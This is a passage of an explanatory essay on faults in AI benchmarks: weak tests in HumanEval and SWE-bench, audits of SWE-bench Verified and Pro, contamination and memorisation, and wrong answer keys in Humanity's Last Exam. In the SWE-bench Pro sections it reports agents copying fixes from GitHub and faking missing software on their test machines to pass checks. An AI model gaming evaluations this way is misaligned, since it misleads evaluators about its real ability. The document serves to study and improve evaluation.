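Writing hundreds of good tests by hand for every problem is laborious, so researchers automated it. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) reported false-pass rates of 30% to 60% in existing datasets and reduced the rate to 4% in their own, partly by generating extra tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built a tool, EvalPlus, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. They describe their study as the first to show that such benchmarks have inadequate tests, but Li, Choi and colleagues had already reported the problem.

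The EvalPlus researchers manually wrote new reference solutions for all 164 problems and added contracts for 83 of them. Contracts are explicit rules about what counts as a valid input. EvalPlus then works in four steps.

To generate seed inputs, EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing inputs, and asks for more, such as difficult edge cases in the same format. This produced about 30 new inputs per problem. A language model is useful because some functions only accept inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce.

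Asking ChatGPT for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, so a simple program makes the rest by mutation, which means altering the inputs it already has. It adds or subtracts 1 from a number, or removes, repeats or replaces an item in a list. If the new input satisfies the contract, the program adds it to the pool and can alter it again. The program generates about 1,000 more inputs for each problem this way, within a limit of one hour.

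EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on each test input and fails the program if the outputs differ, so nobody has to work out the right answers by hand. It also fails programs that take more than four times as long as the reference solution, but it allows every program at least 0.2 seconds per check.

One example from Liu and colleagues is a function that should return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version builds the correct list but then returns `list(set(common_elems))`, which converts the list to a set and back. The conversion is unnecessary because the list already has no repeats, and it can undo the sorting because Python sets do not preserve order. The original test input, [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], happens to produce the correct result, [2, 3]. Given [6, 8, 1] twice, the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1,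 6, 8]. A human reviewer could easily miss the mistake.

HumanEval+ has an average of 764 checks per problem, which take time to run. As a final step, Liu and colleagues looked for a much smaller set that still runs every branch of the code that the full set runs and catches the same wrong programs, both those broken deliberately and those written by language models. About 16 checks per problem were enough. When choosing the checks for scoring a model, they left out that model's own wrong programs to keep the comparison fair. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 88.4% on the original checks, 76.2% on the full new set and 78.0% on the small one.

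Sixteen randomly chosen tests would catch a program that fails on 2% of inputs only about 28% of the time. The small set does far better because its tests were chosen for their ability to catch wrong programs from other models. Choosing tests only to cover every branch was much less effective, and GPT-4 still scored 86.0%.

### Scores, rankings and wrong reference solutions

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and nearly all their scores fell. The table gives some of the results for one attempt per problem.

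| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% |

For GPT-4, this means about 20 of the 145 programs that HumanEval had accepted failed the new checks. The paper's headline drops of up to 28.9% are relative to the original score, not percentage points. Its text also gives GPT-4's relative drop as 13.1%, but the scores in its table work out to 13.8%.

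Some programs failed the new checks without giving a wrong answer. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues attribute part of the fall to programs that compute Fibonacci-like sequences slowly because they recalculate the same numbers. Whether such a program is wrong depends on its intended use, and the problem descriptions don't usually mention speed.

The ranking also changed, with Phind-CodeLlama, an openly available model, moving from slightly behind ChatGPT to slightly ahead of it. But the final gap is only six problems out of 164, or about 4 points, and by Miller's formula a score near 65% on a test this small has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence that Phind-CodeLlama was better at programming. The evidence that scores fell is much stronger, because it comes from running the same programs on more inputs.

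Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%) by comparing them with their own. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were very slow. One of the defective solutions was supposed to recognise valid dates. It used a condition of the form "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30", in which the month requirement was meant to apply to both limits. Python groups "and" before "or", so the solution rejected any day above 30 in any month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the mistake.

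### What more checks cannot repair

A wrong reference solution does more harm as checks are added, because EvalPlus takes the expected answers from it. If the faulty date function had been the reference, every new check on the 31st of a month would have failed correct programs. Liu and colleagues therefore had to rewrite the reference solutions first.

Generated inputs can also be faulty. Li and colleagues' dataset has few false passes, but *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the tests for 35 of the 122 problems it examined there rejected solutions the dataset lists as correct. Some tests accepted only one answer where the problem allows several. Others used altered inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. EvalPlus's contracts guard against the second fault, but only if the contract is correct.

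Extra checks also don't make a vague description clearer. If the description leaves open what a function should do with an empty list, a check on the empty list penalises one reasonable reading. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which presents a family of code models, adopted HumanEval+ and raised this concern about the original benchmarks. *VeriContest* (2026) starts from formal specifications and programs proved to satisfy them, and derives about 246 checks per problem. It also tested the specifications by feeding them wrong answers. One specification was mathematically unambiguous but left out something its author meant, so it accepted [-9, -8] as a pair of positions in a list.

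A program can also pass every check and still be insecure or hard to maintain. Speed is easier to measure, but still difficult. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a 2026 review, reports that Le and colleagues reran 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks for efficient code and found that only 6.11% of the solutions supplied as fast examples were significantly faster than the ordinary ones on the checks provided.

Memorised answers are the most serious problem for HumanEval today. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found solutions to a significant portion of HumanEval's problems in two large training collections, and models did much better on problems where they had seen similar solutions. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) describes two less direct forms of leakage, in which developers train a model on synthetic exercises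 that resemble the test or choose between versions of a model by their HumanEval scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that some models have memorised HumanEval. Researchers gave models one HumanEval problem and let them keep writing after they had answered it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out the next problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typing error from the original. Across many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark. Its score fell from 100% to 3.66% when the researchers counted every reproduced problem as wrong. MiMo-V2.5-Base, from Xiaomi, fell from 98.78% to 25.76%. These lower scores probably understate the models' ability, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. Two other models reproduced less than 10% of the problems, so this degree of leakage is not inevitable.

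The same two models reproduced only 6.1% and 7.9% of HumanEval+, but these low rates are weak evidence against leakage. A problem counted as leaked only if the model also reproduced the reference solution word for word, and Liu and colleagues had replaced those solutions. Because the problems themselves are unchanged, a model that has memorised a correct program will still pass, whether there are eight checks or 764.

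### HumanEval in 2026

In 2024, *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* still called reporting a HumanEval score practically mandatory for a competitive code model. By April 2026, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* acknowledged that the benchmark was "relatively easy by 2025 standards". Even without the leaks, scores of 98% and 100% leave almost no room to tell strong models apart. Evaluators have moved to larger tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, which also had weak checks, and to problems published after a model's training data ends.

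Researchers still use HumanEval for experiments that need a small, fixed set of problems. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares the complexity of programs written by different arrangements of models, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+ to study the wording of instructions. Others use it to compare smaller open models. In one comparison, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), several models wrote code that was correct except for stray characters Python could not read. The evaluators had to remove these before running the checks, or correct programs would have failed.

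Researchers now also test how well models can write test cases. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) uses 118,611 wrong programs that people submitted to a programming contest site. These programs all pass the basic tests and fail only on particular inputs, and the models have to find inputs that expose the mistakes.

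## SWE-bench: filtered, replaced and withdrawn

Each HumanEval problem requires one short function. Professional programmers mostly change large programs that other people wrote, and SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can do that. For about two years, companies quoted SWE-bench scores whenever they released a coding model. In that time OpenAI published a filtered version, stopped using that version, recommended a successor and then withdrew the recommendation.

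### How a bug report becomes a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug describes it in an "issue". Somebody then submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Careful contributors also add automatic checks that confirm the bug is gone.

Jimenez and colleagues turned these records into a benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and dropped any whose code would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

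One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue describes a login function that queries the database even when nobody has entered a username. The maintainers added two lines that make the function stop immediately if the username or password is missing. The model receives the issue and Django's code from before the fix. It writes its own change, called a patch, without seeing the original fix or the checks. The grader then applies the patch and runs two sets of checks.

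1. Fail-to-pass checks fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. For the Django task, such a check could attempt a login without a username and count the database queries. Every task has at least one.
2. Pass-to-pass checks pass both before and after the original fix. They are regression tests, which programmers keep to make sure that a change has not broken anything else.

The model solves the task only if every check in both sets passes. This is more realistic than HumanEval, but the contributor who wrote the fail-to-pass checks only wanted to confirm one particular fix, so the checks may reject good fixes or accept bad ones.

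### SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original tasks were unfair. Some checks were too specific, some issues were too vague, and some checks failed because of the version of Python on the testing computer. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers judging each one independently. They kept 500, which OpenAI released that August as SWE-bench Verified.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the benchmark for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI's reviewers had estimated that 39% of the tasks would take an engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes, and that another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. A high score therefore means that a system can make small,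 well-described repairs to famous Python projects. Scores also depend on the harness. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% in one harness and 70.2% in another built for the benchmark.

Brand and Denain also looked for tasks that were still faulty. They found 85 of the 500 tasks that none of the five best systems could solve, checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. From that rate they estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which they considered relatively low.

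### Wrong patches that passed

Like HumanEval, SWE-bench sometimes accepts wrong programs because its tests cover too few cases. *UTBoost* (Yu et al., 2025) used a language model to write additional tests and ran them on patches that had already passed. Of these patches, 92 of 584 (15.7%) turned out to be wrong in Verified, and 170 of 599 (28.4%) in Lite, another subset of SWE-bench.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from a task about fitting curves to data with missing values. The check only covered data in which both the x and y values were missing, so a wrong patch from an IBM system passed. The paper also cites a second pair of figures from Yu and colleagues, which show that agents could pass without fixing the issue on 5.3% of Verified's tasks and 7.7% of Lite's. These figures are lower than the shares of wrong patches because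 they count tasks, and one task with weak checks can let through wrong patches from many systems.

A later project, SWE-ABS, went further by writing plausible but wrong patches and adding checks to catch them. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, report that these checks rejected about 20% of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard, and that all 30 changed rank. But Brand and Denain warn that a new check can be so strict that only the original fix passes, in which case the evaluators reject correct patches instead of accepting wrong ones.

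### OpenAI's audit of Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, and published its findings on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of them, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

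| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Checks insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Checks cover functions that the issue never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a program that inspects Python code, illustrates the largest group. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and the issue is a request to add type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds) to those diagrams. The contributor who solved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The checks import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model's solution that draws correct diagrams but gives the helper a different name therefore fails with an import error before any diagram is checked.

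OpenAI's example of checks that cover too much comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, zero is a valid answer, because 289 and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17. The function failed to return zero, and the task is to fix this issue. The original pull request fixed it and two other issues, and also made the function work when p is not a prime number. The checks cover all of these changes, so models often made the requested repair correctly but failed because they had not made the others.

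The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and 80.9% would be close to the ceiling. (The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that 59.4% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which is more than three times too high.)

That ceiling is not firm, though, because GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's own models, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If a model scores 80.9%, or about 404 tasks, and 31 of those are among the 82 faulty ones, it has solved about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. It could therefore appear close to the ceiling while still failing about one sound task in ten.

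### Testing whether models remembered the answers

One task in Verified is almost impossible to solve from the issue alone, because it requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly request. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. The model had apparently learned about the later release and used that knowledge to pass the check.

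OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for this kind of memory. It used the following procedure for each task in Verified.

1. GPT-5, acting as the questioner, received the task's identifier, the issue, the original fix and the checks.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different prompts to get the model under test to reproduce details of the task, and adjusted its approach after each reply.
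3. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information appeared in each reply, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. Another judge reviewed the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. Staff then read the strong cases that OpenAI published.

All three models could reproduce at least some original fixes or wording. GPT-5.2 received part of the sentence about Django's login function and wrote the two-line fix, including the condition on the password, which the sentence does not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from a fix in an astronomy library word for word. Gemini produced the issue and the fix from a task's identifier alone.

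The probe gives strong evidence that the models had seen some of these tasks or the projects' later code. It gives much weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks with strong contamination. A model that recalls a fix under persistent questioning also may not use it during a test. However, OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, because they know details that the issues leave out.

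OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other companies do the same. Until somebody built something better, it suggested using SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published *SWE-Bench Pro* in September 2025 (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and some tasks would take a professional hours or days. Anyone can download the public part, which has 731 tasks from 11 projects. The other tasks come from 12 projects in a held-out set and 18 private projects belonging to start-ups.

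Scale AI tried to prevent both problems that OpenAI later found in Verified. To make the checks fairer, its experts wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, the names of functions that the checks would use. Scale AI also tried to limit contamination by choosing public projects with copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a web page about the benchmark, argues that companies are therefore unlikely to have trained on this code. Nobody outside the companies can check this, but OpenAI's probe found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

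Pro also looked much harder than Verified at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best score, 23.3%, while leading models scored over 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the best score on Pro's public tasks was 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI used an automatic filter to check the instructions, the checks and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. It then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the code and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

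OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: checks that are too strict, instructions that omit something the checks require, misleading instructions, and checks that are too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify a single space but whose hidden check accepts only two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

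### How models scored 80% when 30% of the tasks were broken

A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, it must have passed at least 105 of them.

Part of the answer is that "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The agent-assisted review named lenient checks as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. Taking these tasks out leaves the ones where a correct solution may fail:

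| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly too lenient | about 30 | about 69 |
| Tasks that may reject correct work | about 170 | about 180 |
| Highest score if nobody passes those | 561 (77%) | 551 (75%) |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Passes still unexplained | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Lenient checks explain more than half of the gap, but not all of it. The figures are rough because a task can have several faults at once.

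Models can also pass an unfair check by guessing which of several reasonable answers it accepts, and a model that has been trained on a lot of code will often choose the conventional one. On the Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu consider too strict, the top 30 entries still passed 31% on average. At the same rate, models would pass 50 to 60 of the 170 or 180 unfair tasks in Pro. That would be more than enough to close the gap, and would mean that the best model had solved about 95% of the sound tasks. However, the 31% may include remembered answers, so it can't be attributed to guessing alone.

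Some models copied the fix. Programmers' tools keep a history of every change to a project, and *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that the files supplied for Pro could still contain changes made after the task was set, including the solution. Models could also find the fix on GitHub if the evaluators left the internet connection on. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Losing the other 114 would lower its score on the 731 tasks by about 16 percentage points. Another group found that after it closed such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

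Copying on that scale could explain the whole gap for a model that did it, but models differ a lot. When Dan and colleagues left the connection open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs. Nothing published about the 80.3% score shows how much of it, if any, came from copying.

Memorisation is the hardest explanation to measure. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the companies mention it in their own footnotes. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it put an asterisk on the model's SWE-bench Pro score because of evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its screening for memorisation had flagged some of the problems in both SWE-bench Verified and Pro.

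The best model's score probably reflects a great deal of real ability, along with lenient checks, copying, guessing and remembering. The lenient checks and the copying are well documented. How much the model guesses and how much it remembers is mostly unknown, because both produce the same patch.

### How far to trust the audits

Both audits closely examined only selected tasks. The 138 tasks from Verified were those that o3 did not solve consistently, and unfair checks make tasks harder to pass, so the 59.4% can't be extended to the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so they are possible, but some may have checks that are too lenient, which an audit of failures would not find. For Pro, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. If the filter missed broken tasks among the other 445, the true number is higher.

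Aggarwal and Hu avoided this problem by examining every task in Verified and the public part of Pro, though only for checks that are too strict. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each read the task's description and checks and judged whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that would fail. A task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. They tested the method on tasks that earlier human reviews or consistent results had already settled. It caught 89% of the tasks known to be too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones.

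The method flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. One flagged task is to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The check accepts only "0-0-0" as the result, a value that doesn't appear in the issue. A fix that returns whatever the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the check.

The 23% for Verified is higher than the 16% from OpenAI's audit, partly because it includes tasks that most models pass. Aggarwal and Hu count a task as too strict if its tests would reject a reasonable fix, even when nearly every model writes a different fix that passes. That's a sensible standard for a fair test, but it means the 23% doesn't directly measure how many points models lose.

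To see how the strict checks affected scores, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen them and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. This time 61% passed. Loosening any check lets more patches through, good or bad, so they also loosened checks on tasks that neither model had flagged, and there 29% passed. They looked at patches from five of those unflagged tasks, and in four the patches missed a case that a proper fix should cover. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. Crediting all of the 61% would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the top 30 scores, which they treat as an upper limit.

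OpenAI also competes on these scores. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed Pro from its index of coding agents because models could copy the answers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. After the change, according to The Decoder, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI published its audit of Pro the following month. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish the verdicts on individual tasks from either audit, so nobody else can check them.

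This is a less serious reason for doubt because OpenAI's audits are not the only evidence. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, found that strict checks were common in both benchmarks. Scale AI, which had good reason to defend Pro, has since repaired or removed most of Pro's public tasks.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Passing every check is also a lower standard than human contributors must meet, since a maintainer reads their code before merging it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, published a study comparing the two standards. Four maintainers of three projects in Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

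Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also asked them to review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the checks. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

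METR cautions that this does not show a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor whose patch is rejected gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic tools they normally use. The study does show, however, that a score of 60% on Verified does not mean a system can resolve 60% of a project's issues without help.

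In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the checks, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI found unfair faults in most of the tasks it audited, but it had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. With only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch could be close to 20%, which is compatible with OpenAI's 16% for the whole benchmark.

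### What has replaced Pro

OpenAI did not name a successor to Pro. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose, instead of more tasks taken from old pull requests.

Scale AI instead repaired Pro with the AI company Reflection AI and released the result in October 2026 as SWE-Bench Pro V2. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers ruled on every fault that AI agents had reported in a last round of checking. If a hidden check required something that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions rather than weakening the check. If the checks themselves were at fault, they usually discarded the task. For each task with corrected instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution then had to solve it from the text alone.

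Dan and colleagues counted each task under the fault that its main repair addressed:

| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the checks | 10 | 5 |
| Checks require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Checks miss part of the change or test incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or test environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
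| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Of the 731 tasks, 480 (66%) needed repair or removal. This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but about half of the 480 only had problems in the grading software or test environment. The top four rows, which concern the instructions and checks, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's figure. The two groups used different categories, so the close match is partly luck.

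In one repaired task, a program has to list the applications installed on a Mac. Under the original instructions, the program was to use the name of an application's folder if it couldn't read the application's name. Models therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden check accepted only "Sample". No system had solved the task until the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems they then tried solved it.

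V2 also blocks internet access and removes the project's later history. It runs the checks on a fresh copy of the project, because some agents had faked missing software on the computer where they worked.

Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, failing four, so the repaired benchmark was saturated on release. Dan and colleagues accept that small differences between the top scores no longer mean anything, and recommend V2 for comparing smaller or cheaper models and as a regression test for coding products. Scores vary more on a subset of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues also admit that their precautions don't stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data. Since the tasks and their solutions are older than the models, 99.4% may overstate how well Opus 5 would do on unfamiliar code.

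Several other versions of Pro are now in use. Another research group revised 102 tasks and called the result SWE-Bench Pro Verified. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses 618 of the 731 tasks, leaving out those that published audits had shown to be faulty. Epoch AI also uses a subset of the older Verified benchmark. Its tracking page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still reports results on the 484 tasks that run reliably on Epoch's computers. Readers therefore need to know which version was used to interpret a score on "SWE-bench" or "Pro".

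Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, built by the company Datacurve. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as 113 expert-reviewed problems in five programming languages, taken from private code to reduce contamination. Its instructions are much shorter than Pro's. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of the 113 tasks leave some requirement unclear, meaning that the instructions don't state it and most models that pass the official checks ignore it. Unlike the pylint task, where good work fails, these tasks don't lower scores, but it is uncertain whether the passing solutions are complete.

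AI companies also use their own private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE but did not publish what it contains or who reviewed it. Keeping the tasks secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents the outside review that exposed the faults in Verified and Pro. Ganhotra wants every published score, including scores on private tests, to come with an audit trail covering what reviewers found and removed, the assumptions behind the checks and how the makers looked for leaks.

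For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 new tasks for 87 open-source projects. As a compromise between secrecy and review, Pigott published 24 of the tasks with their graders and kept the other 76 private. Nearly half of the tasks also come with sample patches that test the grader: a correct solution that differs from the official one, a lazy one and one designed to cheat. The grader has to classify all of them correctly before the task is used. SWE-bench never had such a direct test for both false passes and false fails.

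In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra followed with 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. These scores are lower than on Pro partly because Pigott chose final 100 tasks that were difficult for current models. In Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries could solve, so choosing difficult tasks can easily bring in unfair ones. The sample patches guard against this, but more than half of the tasks don't have them.

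## FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answer keys in hard tests

By 2025, the best language models scored over 90% on many popular tests of academic knowledge, so researchers began writing tests that only specialists could pass. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath are two of the best known. They are simpler to grade than SWE-bench because each question has one short answer, which the grader only has to compare with the key. But if the key is wrong, the grader marks a correct answer wrong. Reviewers of both tests later found faults in a large share of the questions.

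### How the two tests were made

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The best 550 questions won prizes of $500 or $5,000, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer, which another model compares with the answer key.

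Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to try each question on several leading models. All the models had to fail an exact-answer question, and at most one could get a multiple-choice question right. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that met this standard and went to human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. On the finished test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are low partly by design.

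Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 70 mathematicians, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A specialist typically needs several hours for a problem, and several days for the hardest. All but 12 problems in the current version are private. A model taking the test can run Python while it works, and submits a short program that outputs its answer.

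Epoch AI had expert mathematicians check every problem for mistakes and ambiguity, rate its difficulty and look for ways to guess the answer without doing the mathematics. Its account of this review doesn't make clear whether Epoch AI also rejected problems that models of the time could solve, as the makers of HLE did.

### How filtering concentrates errors

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. Models solve 80% of the other 950. They match a wrong key only 2% of the time, because they would have to make the same mistake as the question's author. The organisers then drop every question on which the models match the key.

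| | Submitted | Models pass (dropped) | Models fail (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key | 950 | 760 | 190 |
| Wrong key | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 761 | 239 |

Of the 239 questions kept, 49, or about 20%, have a wrong key. The error rate has quadrupled without any new mistakes because the filter removes most of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones.

If e is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, s the share of sound questions that models solve and m the share of wrong keys that they match, then

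share of wrong keys among failed questions = e(1 − m) / [ e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s) ]

The result depends heavily on s. With the same 5% of wrong keys, questions with wrong keys make up about 9% of failed questions if models solve half of the sound questions, 51% if they solve 95% and 84% if they solve 99%. Filtering against a stronger model therefore produces a harder test with a larger proportion of errors.

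A perfect solver would answer all 190 sound questions correctly and be marked wrong on the other 49, for a score of 79.5%. To score higher, a system would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key, either because it made the same mistakes or because it had seen the key.

The supposed 80% is close to the actual rate for HLE, where about 81% of attempts failed to get past the models. At that rate, wrong keys in only 3% of attempts would mean wrong keys in 15% of the questions that got through. This estimate is rough because several attempts may be versions of one question, and because human reviewers then cut the 13,000 questions much further and presumably caught some errors.

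Even a benchmark whose questions weren't filtered at the start can have this problem. After its release, questions with wrong answer keys become a larger share of those that models still fail, much as tasks with overly strict checks became a larger share of the unsolved tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, carried out with independent experts and Crow, its AI agent for searching scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted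 share at 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

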